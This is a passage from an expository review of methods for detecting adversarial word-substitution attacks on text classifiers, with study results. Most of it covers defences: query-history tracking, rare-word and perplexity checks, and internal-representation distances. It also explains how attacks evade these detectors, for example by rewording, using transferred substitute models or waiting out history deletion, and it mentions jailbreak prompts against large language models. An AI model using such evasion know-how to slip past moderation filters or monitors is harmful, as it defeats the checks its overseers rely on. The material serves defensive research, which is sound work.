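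The label-conflict rule reduces false alarms by also using the classifier's answer. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) applies a similar idea to query histories. Honest queries can also resemble one another, as when a surveillance camera sends many nearly identical frames. But an attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the classifier's probabilities follow a pattern over time that the researchers do not expect from ordinary frames. Their detector first looks for similar queries and then for that pattern. In series that mixed honest and attack queries, it had a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for existing methods.

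It is unclear how well this would carry over to text. If a moderation filter wrongly blocks someone's comment, they may reword it until it gets through. Each new version depends on the filter's response to the previous one, as in an attack, so the two patterns could look much alike.

Storing queries also puts users' privacy at risk. Chen and colleagues warn against storing them for longer than necessary, and their detector keeps only the 256 numbers for each image. Blacklight keeps only hashes and can delete them regularly. Hashing does not fully protect text, because anyone who can run the same hash function can check whether a stored query contains a guessed phrase. Deleting the history sooner protects users better, but the detector can then no longer compare an attacker's new queries with the deleted ones. Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that, with daily deletion, the fastest of their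 image attacks would take about three years if the attacker waited for each deletion before continuing. A text attack that needs only 100 queries might take little more than three months if each deletion lets one more query through.

Some attacks send the target classifier no trial queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to craft the altered text, and submits only the result. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator can't detect such an attack from its query history, and that adversarial inputs made for one model often fool another. If nobody posted the original either, the operator has nothing to look up and must judge the text by its wording or by how the classifier responds to it.

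## Looking for traces in the wording itself

Because an attack program picks words to confuse the target classifier rather than to fit the sentence, its substitute may be rarer than the word a person would have used, or it may clash with the words around it, as "hand" does in the altered *Caddyshack II* review. If attacks regularly leave such marks, a detector can look for them by comparing the input with ordinary English, without needing the original.

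Most of the words are still the writer's own, so the detector has to find a few odd words among many normal ones and distinguish them from the odd words people write themselves.

### A detector built for paraphrases

In 2019, Nguyen-Son and colleagues built a detector that measures how a sentence's wording differs from what a person would write. One of their examples is a review praising a film for "steering clear of knee-jerk reactions and quick solutions". A paraphrasing program changed "knee-jerk reactions" to "various responses" and, earlier in the sentence, "it's a work" to "is the work". The result is blander and slightly ungrammatical, and a sentiment classifier gave it four stars instead of five.

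The detector first pairs each word in the sentence with every other word, measures their similarity by the distance between their word vectors, and keeps the closest 70% of the pairs. It then groups these pairs by part of speech, so all pairs of a determiner and a verb, for example, go together. The mean and variance of the distances in each group become features, the numbers a learning algorithm works from. With 45 parts of speech, there are 1,035 possible groups and so 2,070 features. They are meant to capture coherence, which the researchers expected to be higher in human writing.

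Next, the detector looks up how often each word occurs in a very large collection of web text, and again computes a mean and a variance for each part of speech. It also counts the words in the sentence and any phrases of up to five words that occur twice in a row, because the paraphraser tends to shorten sentences and sometimes repeats words, as in "own own hot air". Finally, the detector replaces each word with its part of speech and records the resulting n-grams of up to three items. "For the", "For a" and "In the" all become a preposition followed by a determiner, so the detector can recognise a sentence pattern whatever the words are.

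To test the detector, the researchers ran 11,855 sentences from film reviews through the paraphraser and kept the 1,489 pairs in which the paraphrase received a different sentiment label from the original. They used about 600 of these 2,978 sentences for the final test and never split a pair between training and testing. The detector's accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 77.0% for the best earlier method, which other researchers had designed to recognise machine translation. The difference amounts to about 30 sentences.

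These paraphrases changed far more than a few words, and much of what made them detectable would be missing after a word-substitution attack. The table shows how well each group of features worked alone with the learning algorithm that performed best overall. The last column is an estimate of what would remain after word substitution.

| Features | Accuracy alone | Trace left by word substitution |
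|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 75.2% | Little, because a synonym is usually the same part of speech |
| Similarity between words | 73.8% | Some, but only in pairs that include a substitute |
| Word frequency | 69.2% | Some, but only at the replaced words |
| Length and repeated phrases | 66.7% | Almost none |

### Rare substitutes

The paraphraser preferred common words. "Responses" occurs about 19 million times in the web collection, and "reactions" only about 7 million times. Word-substitution attacks tend to do the opposite, as Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found when they counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the target classifier's training data. In IMDB reviews altered by PWWS, the average replaced word occurred about 1,000 times and the average substitute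 about 80 times. (These are averages on a logarithmic scale, so a few very common words don't dominate them.)

The two findings are compatible because the programs choose words differently. A paraphraser writes a new sentence word by word and favours probable words. A substitution attack takes a word that a person wrote, which is likely to be common, and replaces it with one from a thesaurus, where many entries are rare. The gap appears even when the attack doesn't search for harmful words. Mozes and colleagues also replaced random words with random synonyms, and the gap was larger than with PWWS (about 2,000 occurrences against 30).

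In one-sentence film reviews altered by PWWS, the replaced words occurred about 120 times in the training data on average, and their substitutes about 18 times. Some of this gap comes from substitutes that never occur in the training data. Without them, the substitutes' average rises to about 55.

Mozes and colleagues turned the gap into a detector called FGWS, short for frequency-guided word substitutions. It works in four steps:

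1. Find the rare words in the input, meaning those that occur in the classifier's training data less often than a set threshold.
2. For each rare word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among word vectors. Put the most frequent of these in its place, provided that it is more frequent than the word itself.
3. Run the target classifier on both versions and measure how far its confidence in its first answer falls.
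4. Flag the input if the fall exceeds a second threshold.

In symbols, let *z* be the input, *z′* the version with common words, *y* the label that the classifier gives to *z*, and *p(y | z)* its confidence in that label. FGWS flags *z* if

*p(y | z) − p(y | z′) > γ*.

The wording determines which words to change, but the verdict depends on the classifier's reaction.

In one example, the classifier labelled the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", the classifier labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS then replaced both rare words with more common ones, which happened to be the originals, and confidence in "negative" fell by 56 points to about 0.1%.

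The researchers set *γ* so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the clean texts in a validation set. They chose the frequency threshold using texts altered by a simple attack, so tuning FGWS requires some adversarial texts. They tested it with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, as the target classifier. On IMDB reviews, FGWS caught 76.4% of the texts altered by PWWS at a false positive rate of 9.3%. On one-sentence reviews, it caught 65.6% at a false positive rate of 11.4%.

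FGWS makes mistakes because people use rare words too, and replacing one with a more common "synonym" can change the meaning. In one clean review, it changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "Kevin Pitch". In another, which said "I wholeheartedly recommend this DVD", it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" and "Munich" with "Germany", along with several other words. The classifier's prediction went from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative, so FGWS raised a false alarm.

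FGWS missed an altered review of the horror film *Graduation Day* in which the only change was from "old killings" to "ancient killings". "Old" occurs about 3,000 times in the training data and "ancient" only about 160 times, but "ancient" was still too common for FGWS to replace. This is a basic weakness of the method, because the measured gap in frequency is between a substitute and the word it replaced, and without the original, FGWS can only check whether a word is rare in absolute terms.

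An attacker could also choose substitutes that are as common as the words they replace. When Mozes and colleagues imposed that restriction, attacks succeeded much less often because there were fewer words to choose from. It remained unclear whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

### Words that fit badly

FGWS ignores the context when it decides which words are suspicious. Perplexity, by contrast, measures how well the words of a text fit together. A language model such as GPT-2 reads the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of *N* words, the perplexity is

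*PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))*.

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if each word were drawn from 50 equally likely words. (In practice, the model works with pieces of words.) A detector can use perplexity as its detection score and flag texts that score too high, without querying the target classifier.

Because perplexity averages over the whole text, a few substitutes may barely change it. Suppose that each substitute is 150 times less probable than the original word (an invented figure) and doesn't affect the probabilities of other words. If the attacker replaces a share *s* of the words, perplexity is multiplied by 150 to the power *s*. In Guo and colleagues' tests, TextFooler changed 5.4% of the words in IMDB reviews and 14.4% in AG News items. At those rates, perplexity would rise by about 31% for the reviews but double for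 the news items.

The results from the 2022 test collection fit this pattern. When Yoo and colleagues used perplexity to detect texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, the AUC was 0.769 on IMDB reviews and 0.910 on AG News. But it was only 0.731 on one-sentence reviews, although TextFooler changes about as large a share of the words there as in news items. An average over so few words probably varies a lot between clean sentences, which would hide the increase in perplexity from the altered words.

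Attackers can use the same score to choose better substitutes. One attack that Mozes and colleagues tested is a genetic algorithm, which creates many altered versions of a text and combines the most successful ones. Their implementation uses GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each substitute together with the five words on either side, to avoid words that fit badly. A detector could also score short passages so that the rest of the text doesn't dilute the trace, but then a single unusual name might make a clean text look suspicious.

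### Less conspicuous substitutes

The March 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues includes both perplexity and FGWS. The table gives their AUC against four attacks.

| Attack | Perplexity, AG News | Perplexity, IMDB | Perplexity, Yelp | FGWS, AG News | FGWS, IMDB | FGWS, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.886 | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.842 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| PWWS | 0.869 | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
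| BAE | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.716 | 0.709 | 0.703 |
| TF-adj | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.823 |

Both methods do much worse against BAE than against TextFooler. On AG News, the AUC falls from 0.886 to 0.663 for perplexity and from 0.842 to 0.716 for FGWS. BAE uses replacement words suggested by BERT, which tend to fit the context better than thesaurus entries and are less likely to be rare.

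Yoo and colleagues argued in 2022 that FGWS does badly against BAE and TF-adj because it relies on rare words, while both attacks work under stricter constraints and make subtler changes. This explanation fits better than that of Zhu and colleagues, who connect the weakness of FGWS with words that BAE inserts. TF-adj only replaces words, yet FGWS does almost as badly against it on AG News.

The AUC understates how well FGWS works at a tolerable rate of false alarms. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 65.0% of the AG News texts altered by BAE, while perplexity caught 23.0%. FGWS does comparatively worse at looser thresholds, probably because many of the texts it misses score lower than clean ones. In one miss from the original FGWS paper, replacing rare words with common ones raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label from 84.4% to 97.8%, which gives a negative detection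 score. A clean text that starts at 99.9% can't score that low, because its confidence has almost no room to rise.

These FGWS results may still somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Yoo and colleagues tuned its frequency threshold separately for each attack, using other texts altered by the same attack, and the 2026 FGWS results are nearly identical to theirs. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tune the threshold this way. The perplexity results differ more between the two papers. For BAE on AG News, the AUC was 0.730 in 2022 and 0.663 in 2026, so small differences between perplexity scores from different papers mean little.

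An attacker who knows about a detector can adapt to it, but avoiding one kind of detector may leave more traces for another. To evade detectors that examine the classifier's internal numbers, Yoo and colleagues had TextFooler keep changing words after the classifier's answer had flipped. On IMDB reviews with RoBERTa as the target, this raised perplexity's AUC from 0.784 to 0.844 and FGWS's from 0.880 to 0.905. But FGWS offered little protection on AG News in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021), where the attacker could target it along with the classifier.

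### Detectors that memorise replacements

A detector can also learn from examples what altered wording looks like. In 2021, Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained several detectors on pairs of original texts and versions altered by PWWS. The detectors included the 2019 text-complexity detector, an older one based on n-grams, and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar language model. On IMDB reviews altered to fool a CNN, the first two reached accuracies of 80.0% and 81.3%, and RoBERTa reached 95.0%.

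The researchers then noticed that PWWS often reuses the same replacements. Replacements in the development set, which was kept out of training, each also occurred in 1,544 training texts on average. The training set had 26,531 texts, about half of them adversarial, so a typical replacement occurred in more than a tenth of the adversarial texts. A detector could therefore score well by memorising PWWS's most common replacements, without learning how well a word fits its sentence.

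To rule this out, they ran PWWS again without letting it reuse any earlier replacement, then trained and tested the detectors on the new texts. The table shows the accuracies for IMDB reviews that fooled a CNN and for AG News items that fooled a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions.

| Detector | IMDB, replacements reused | IMDB, no reuse | AG News, replacements reused | AG News, no reuse |
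|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 81.3% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| Text complexity | 80.0% | 51.1% | 68.7% | 53.4% |
| BERT | 92.7% | 50.9% | 88.7% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 50.0% | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| XLNet | 94.6% | 50.0% | 92.3% | 62.2% |
| *Number of training texts* | 26,531 | 1,682 | 2,538 | 1,172 |

On the film reviews, every detector fell to about the level of guessing. But the ban on reuse also cut the training set from 26,531 texts to 1,682, and that alone could have hurt the detectors.

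The results on news items suggest that a lack of training data is not the main reason for the drop in accuracy. The news training set shrank by only about half, yet RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50.0%. When replacements were reused, 2,538 texts had been enough to train a good detector.

Another possibility is that the training of the large models failed. A detector gets an accuracy of exactly 50.0% if it gives the same answer for every text. Nguyen-Son and colleagues also tried training BERT with a range of learning rates, which control how much the network changes at each training step. The loss, a measure of its errors, stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing, and further training didn't help. A network of that size can normally memorise a few thousand texts. If this was the loss on the training texts, BERT had not memorised them, perhaps because each original was almost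 identical to a text with the opposite label. But failed training can't be the whole explanation, because the two older detectors, which don't involve training a large network, also did little better than guessing.

To avoid comparing detectors trained on different sets, the researchers also took the detectors trained on the larger set and grouped the development texts by how often their replacements had occurred in training. The language models did markedly worse on texts whose replacements had seldom occurred there. A shortage of data can't explain this difference, because all the detectors were trained on the full set. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a text with few changed words has fewer chances to contain a replacement that also occurred in training, and it would be harder to detect anyway.

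The combined evidence strongly suggests that most of the high accuracy came from repeated replacements, but some other trace may have survived. On the news items without reuse, BERT scored 63.5% and XLNet 62.2%, which chance would not easily explain even with only about 150 test texts. The altered film reviews could also still be detected, since detectors that compare the answers of several classifiers judged about 89% of them correctly.

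The 95.0% may be a fair estimate for an operator whose attackers all use PWWS against the same classifier, because the same program with the same thesaurus will keep finding the same swaps. It is a poor estimate if an attacker uses a different source of synonyms.

### What human readers notice

The 11 human raters in the test by Nguyen-Son and colleagues were right only 62.1% of the time, even though people know far more about ordinary English than an n-gram model does and don't need a list of known replacements. With about 1,100 judgments, that is clearly better than guessing, but it is worse than the detectors did on texts with reused replacements.

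The raters agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.039 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such a low value is not very surprising, because kappa would be only about 0.06 even if every rater independently had a 62.1% chance of being right about each text. Asking whether a text came from a human or a machine was also awkward, because a person had written nearly all of every adversarial text.

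In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) improved the question by telling 378 participants that a program might have altered a text by replacing some of its words. Each participant first judged five adversarial texts and five unrelated originals. Participants suspected 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals, for an accuracy of about 69%.

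The texts in this study had at most 50 words, and the attacks changed up to 40% of those words. Two odd words in a review as long as the *Caddyshack II* one would probably be harder to notice. The source of the substitutes affected how often people suspected an attack, just as it affects detectors' results. Participants suspected 65.5% of the texts altered by PWWS but only 50.6% of those altered by BAE.

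Clarity mattered even more. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants to rate how clear each text's meaning was. Participants suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". That is close to the 21.4% for originals, so an altered text that still reads well is only slightly more likely to arouse suspicion than an original.

### Recognising replaced words without examples of attacks

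The experiment without reused replacements shows the danger of training a detector on one attack's output, but a model might still learn from ordinary text which words are out of place. *ELECTRA* (2020) introduced a training method that does almost exactly this. A generator network fills gaps in ordinary text with plausible words, and a discriminator network learns to decide whether each word in the result is original or a replacement. If the generator happens to restore the original word, that word counts as original.

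Zhu and colleagues argue that this is the skill needed to find an attacker's substitutes. The discriminator trains on replacements at random positions in ordinary text, not on an attack's output, so it can't memorise the replacement pairs that a particular attack often uses. RoBERTa, which failed in the 2021 experiment, had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, but that training was in filling gaps. It had to learn to tell altered texts from clean ones using at most a few thousand labelled texts, whereas ELECTRA's discriminator had already been trained on a very similar task.

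Older results suggest that the task is hard when the substitutes are close in meaning. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT on examples of simple attacks to mark altered words. In one-sentence reviews, the F1 score for finding altered words was 0.73 when the substitutes were random and 0.51 when they were close neighbours of the original words. On IMDB reviews, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20, and with close neighbours only about a fifth of the words the model marked had been altered. However, this model was trained on random words and near neighbours, while ELECTRA's generator chooses words that suit the context, which may be better training data for finding subtle substitutes.

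In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an attack had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. Without any further training, ELECTRA's discriminator flagged "hoax", "battalion" and most of "leiter", but it also flagged the genuine word "chief" earlier in the item. In clean sentences, the words it rates as least natural are typically proper nouns, rare names and connecting words, so a detector that relied on these ratings alone could flag many unaltered texts. Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator only to choose which words to mask.

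## Comparing with clean examples inside the model

An operator who runs the target classifier can also examine the numbers the classifier computes before it produces an answer. Each layer of a neural network turns the text into a new list of numbers, called a representation. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers. Detectors usually take the 768 numbers that a layer computes for a marker at the start of the text, because BERT classifiers use that marker as a summary of the whole text. They then compare these numbers with those for clean texts, normally the classifier's training texts.

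### Why a small edit may be large inside the classifier

Substituting a few words makes little difference to a text by a distance that counts words, but it may change the classifier's internal representation of the text much more. The label depends on the last representation, so an attack has to move that representation across the boundary between two labels, however few words it replaces.

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, build on this idea. They assume that texts with the same predicted label lie together in a separate region, and that an attack pushes a text from one region into another. The altered text gets the new label but doesn't really resemble the training texts with that label, so it should be unusually far from them.

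The argument has a gap, because a text's representation can cross a decision boundary without moving far. If the classifier only just labels a review "negative", a small change is enough to flip the label. Attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered text may end up just past the boundary.

### Distance to the nearest training texts

Liu and colleagues turned their assumption into a detector called MDRE, short for MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method. It works in three steps:

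1. Collect the training texts that get the same label from the target classifier as the input does.
2. Compute representations of the input and of these training texts with several language models. For each model, record the distance from the input to the nearest training text.
3. Give these distances to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds its inputs. It has learned the weights from examples of adversarial and clean texts.

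If *hⱼ(z)* is the representation of the input *z* in model *j*, the recorded distance is

*dⱼ(z) = min ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(r)‖*, over all training texts *r* with *f(r) = f(z)*.

The researchers used BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and a fourth language model, BART, because no single model captures meaning perfectly. On IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT, the distance in BERT alone gave an accuracy of 75.4%, and adding the other three models raised it only to 75.6%. Each of the others alone reached between 59.6% and 68.6%, so the changes were easiest to detect with the type of model that the attack had targeted. BERT had no such advantage on MultiNLI, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT alone reached 59.0% there, and BART alone 63.7%.

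Liu and colleagues also adapted local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure that other researchers had used to detect altered images. It depends on how the distances to a text's neighbours are spread, and their overall size doesn't matter. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius finds twice as many of them. On a plane it finds four times as many, and in *d* dimensions 2 to the power *d* times as many. LID estimates *d* from the distances *r₁* to *rₖ* to the *k* nearest clean texts:

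*LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹*.

LID is about 1.7 for a text with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 26 for one with neighbours at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4. A text inside a cluster has some neighbours much closer than others. A text that an attack has pushed away from the clean ones is about equally far from all of them, so it should have a high LID. The detector computes LID in each of BERT's 12 layers and gives the 12 numbers to a logistic regression.

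### Distance to a whole class

Both methods depend on individual neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the input with the average of all training texts that have a given label, and takes into account how much those texts vary. If *h* is the input's representation, *μ* the average for the label and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which describes the variation in every direction, the squared distance is

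*M = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)*.

If the representations of positive reviews have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving a text by 1 adds only 0.01 to *M* in the first direction but 100 in the second. A small shift can therefore stand out if clean texts vary little in that direction.

Kimin Lee and colleagues used this distance to detect adversarial images in 2018. Tonni and Dras adapted the method to text in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (2023). They compute a text's distance to the closest label's average in several layers and train a logistic regression on these distances.

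The sensitivity to directions with little variation is also a weakness. Yoo and colleagues found that BERT's representations have variances of only around 10⁻¹² in some directions, and dividing by such tiny numbers magnifies meaningless errors. A few unusual training texts can also pull the average and the covariance away from where most texts lie.

Their own detector, robust density estimation (RDE), addresses both problems. It first uses kernel principal component analysis to reduce the 768 numbers of the last layer to 100 while keeping most of the variation. For each label, it then estimates the average and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the training texts, slightly more than half. The detection score is how improbable the input would be if clean texts followed a bell-shaped distribution with that average and covariance, which amounts to a Mahalanobis distance computed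 from cleaner estimates. RDE needs no adversarial texts for training, and fitting it took about 25 seconds.

### Training examples that influence the answer

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, look for the training examples that most affect the classifier's answer for an input, in addition to those closest to the input.

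Suppose someone retrained the classifier with slightly more weight on one training example. The network's parameters would shift a little, and so would its loss on the input, a measure of error that is low when the classifier is confident in the right label. The training example is helpful if the loss falls and harmful if it rises. Retraining once for every training example would take far too long, so an influence function estimates the effect from the finished classifier:

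*I(r, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(r)*.

Here *∇L(r)* gives the direction in which extra weight on the training example *r* would push the parameters. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves, and its inverse converts the push into a shift in the parameters, which is larger where the loss is flat. *∇L(z)* converts the shift into a change in the loss on the input *z*. A negative result means that *r* is helpful. The correct label of an incoming text is unknown, so a detector has to compute the loss for the label the classifier assigned.

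The training examples most similar to a clean input should largely be the same ones that support the model's answer. A picture of a cat gets the label "cat" because it resembles the cats in the training set, and those cats also support that label. For an adversarial picture, the training examples that support the wrong answer may be far from the picture.

The resulting detector, NNIF (Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions), finds the *M* most helpful and the *M* most harmful training examples. For each one, it records the example's distance from the input and its rank by distance among all the training examples. A logistic regression uses these ranks and distances to decide whether the input is adversarial. On small photographs altered by one attack, Cohen and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.998 using only the distances to the helpful examples.

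Tonni and Dras applied NNIF to text with *M* set to 500. In one MultiNLI example, an attack changed "a figure of speech" to "a digit of speech" in both sentences and replaced one other word, which changed the classifier's answer from "follows" to "contradicts". The most helpful training example for the new answer was a pair of sentences about having women friends. It ranked 2,185th by distance, and the next two most helpful examples ranked 4,956th and 5,473rd. NNIF correctly flagged the altered pair.

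The method is slow because every new text requires an influence estimate for each training example. To save time, Tonni and Dras used a random sample of 6,000 training examples and limited each test to 5,000 originals and 5,000 adversarial texts.

### Accuracy on the same attack

Both text studies used the same genetic algorithm to attack BERT by replacing words with near-synonyms. The table shows how accurately each detector distinguished the altered texts from their originals. The 2022 figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the 2023 figures come from Tonni and Dras. The table also includes FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words with common ones, for comparison.

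| Detector | IMDB, 2022 | IMDB, 2023 | MultiNLI, 2022 | MultiNLI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNIF | – | 89.9% | – | 73.5% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | – | 81.5% | – | 62.1% |
| FGWS | 79.6% | 75.5% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| MDRE | 75.6% | 70.3% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| LID | 84.1% | 67.5% | 58.5% | 58.4% |

NNIF did best on both collections in 2023. On IMDB, though, a detector that substitutes random synonyms reached 88.8%, and the difference of about 23 texts in a test of 2,000 could easily be chance. NNIF's lead on MultiNLI is more convincing, since the next best method, which the table leaves out, reached 69.7%.

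LID and MDRE both scored lower on IMDB in Tonni and Dras's study than in Liu and colleagues', LID by almost 17 points. Tonni and Dras attribute MDRE's drop to having less training data. They used at most 5,000 pairs of original and altered reviews, while Liu and colleagues used all 9,627. The MultiNLI results support this explanation. The attack had produced only 3,240 pairs there, so the limit had no effect, and the results barely changed between the studies.

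Still, a logistic regression with 4 or 12 inputs shouldn't need more than the 8,000 examples it had in 2023. Perhaps the smaller set-up also left fewer stored training texts to search for neighbours, which would directly change both kinds of score. Whatever the cause, LID's 84.1% in 2022 is higher than the Mahalanobis detector's 81.5% in 2023, so the ranking of the methods below NNIF is uncertain.

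The altered texts may also have been easier to detect than most. The attack could replace up to 102 words in an IMDB review, which is about 39% of an average review of 262 words. Li, Xu and colleagues allow only 10%.

### How far the edit moves the text

Tonni and Dras also tested more directly whether an attack moves a text into a different neighbourhood. For 1,000 originals and their altered versions, they collected the training texts nearest to each. They placed these on a two-dimensional map and trained a small classifier to separate the original's neighbours from the altered text's. If the attack had moved a review deep into the other label's region, the two groups should have been easy to separate.

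On IMDB, the average accuracy was 56.4% using the nearest training texts, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 78.1% using the most influential ones. So the altered review seems to keep much the same neighbours, although the classifier's answer now depends on different training texts. On MultiNLI, neither set of training texts gave good separation (56.3% for neighbours and 56.0% for influential texts). A two-dimensional projection of a space with hundreds of dimensions can hide real gaps, so the low figures are only weak evidence that the text has hardly moved.

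With the last hidden layer alone, the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy was 53.6% on IMDB and 49.8% on MultiNLI. It reached the figures in the table only by combining several layers. This also suggests that not every successful attack moves the text far from all clean texts in the last hidden layer, just before the answer.

Yet Yoo and colleagues got good results from the last layer of BERT. Even a plain version of their method, without the two improvements, had an AUC between 0.924 and 0.953 on IMDB, depending on the attack. The two studies used different attacks, and Tonni and Dras added two layers on top of BERT and measured distances there. Either difference could have affected the results, as could the way each group estimated the covariance. The near-chance result from one set-up therefore doesn't show that last layers are useless in general.

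The conflict is smaller if a detector can catch an altered text that has moved only a short way. A text just past the decision boundary is still near its original but far from the typical texts with its new label. In the *Caddyshack II* example, the CNN gave its wrong answer on the altered text a probability of only 0.68, compared with 0.87 for its correct answer on the original.

Yoo and colleagues also tested RDE against their version of TextFooler that keeps going after the classifier's answer changes, which brings the text closer to clean texts with the wrong label. This made the texts harder to detect, and RDE's AUC on IMDB fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT as the target and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa. The researchers recovered part of the loss by adjusting the classifier with 80 adversarial texts that the detector had already caught.

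In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) computed the Mahalanobis distance from BERT's last layer and, separately, from the classifier's final scores, which it converts into probabilities. There is only one score per label, so two to four per text, but the scores gave a slightly higher AUC than the last layer (0.901 against 0.888). With so few numbers, a text probably stands out mainly because the classifier is unusually undecided about it. If so, these detectors are partly detecting closeness to the decision boundary.

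Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, offer a different explanation, which also doesn't require the attack to move the text far. They argue that a well-trained network puts nearly all the information useful for its answer into a few main directions of the representation. A successful attack has to change the text's position along those directions, but replacing words also shifts it along others in which clean texts hardly vary. They call these extra shifts residue and train a linear classifier to detect them. The Mahalanobis distance also gives extra weight to directions with little variation, so it should detect some of the residue, at least when the covariance estimate is good. However, Raina and Gales found that this distance and other detectors designed for images worked poorly on text. Their own detector has to be trained on adversarial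 examples, while RDE does not.

### RDE on larger test collections

Yoo and colleagues built their test collection partly because adversarial texts take a long time to make. Attacking 5,000 IMDB reviews with TF-adj took up to 44 hours. RDE had a higher AUC than perplexity, FGWS and the plain version in 29 of the 30 combinations of data set, attack and classifier they tested.

RDE works much better on long texts than on short ones. With BERT as the target, its AUC was at least 0.95 on IMDB and AG News for all four attacks, but between 0.81 and 0.88 on one-sentence film reviews. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected 54.3% of the one-sentence reviews altered by PWWS, while FGWS detected 79.9%.

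The March 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues confirms RDE's results on longer texts. The table shows the AUC for RDE and for the plain version, which fits the same kind of bell-shaped distribution to all 768 numbers.

| Attack | Plain, AG News | Plain, IMDB | Plain, Yelp | RDE, AG News | RDE, IMDB | RDE, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.651 | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.963 |
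| PWWS | 0.918 | 0.923 | 0.663 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| BAE | 0.912 | 0.936 | 0.663 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| TF-adj | 0.908 | 0.958 | 0.660 | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.949 |

RDE never falls below 0.944, and it does about as well against BAE's natural-sounding substitutes as against the others, unlike perplexity and FGWS. The plain version collapses on Yelp, though RDE starts from the same layer and the same texts. The signal was evidently there, and the plain estimate of the distribution failed to bring it out. (The PWWS and BAE results for the plain version on Yelp are identical in all three measures that Zhu and colleagues report, so one of them may be a copying error.)

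Zhu and colleagues' newer detector, which masks words that look out of place, had a higher AUC than RDE in 11 of the 12 combinations, all but IMDB reviews altered by TF-adj. RDE was also slower, taking 64 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 35 seconds for the newer detector. The more serious limitation is that RDE needs the classifier's internal numbers. A company that trained its own model has these, but an online service usually returns only the model's answers.

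The whole approach looks less effective when tested on a wider range of attacks. Colombo and colleagues added five attacks to the four in the 2022 collection, including some that misspell words. Their detector, LAROUSSE, replaces the Mahalanobis distance with a measure that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. It repeatedly cuts the space of representations in two at random and records what share of the training texts lies on the same side as the input. An input near the centre of its class has many training texts on its side for most cuts, while an outlying one often has few.

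With BERT as the target, this raised the average AUC from 0.888 to 0.920. But to catch 90% of the adversarial texts, LAROUSSE had to flag 32.1% of the clean ones, and the Mahalanobis detector had to flag 49.7%. For two of the attacks on IMDB, choosing a different random set of clean texts could change the false positive rate by more than 30 percentage points.

### Prompts to large language models

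*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied LID to prompts for large language models. Most of the adversarial prompts were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content. Jailbreaks usually differ from ordinary prompts by far more than a few words, and many have no clean original.

The researchers first computed LID for each word, using the other words of the same prompt as its neighbours, and averaged the results. The average was about 10 for both harmless and adversarial prompts. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles and conjunctions, which occur in any prompt. Removing them made the values much steadier but still didn't separate the two kinds of prompt.

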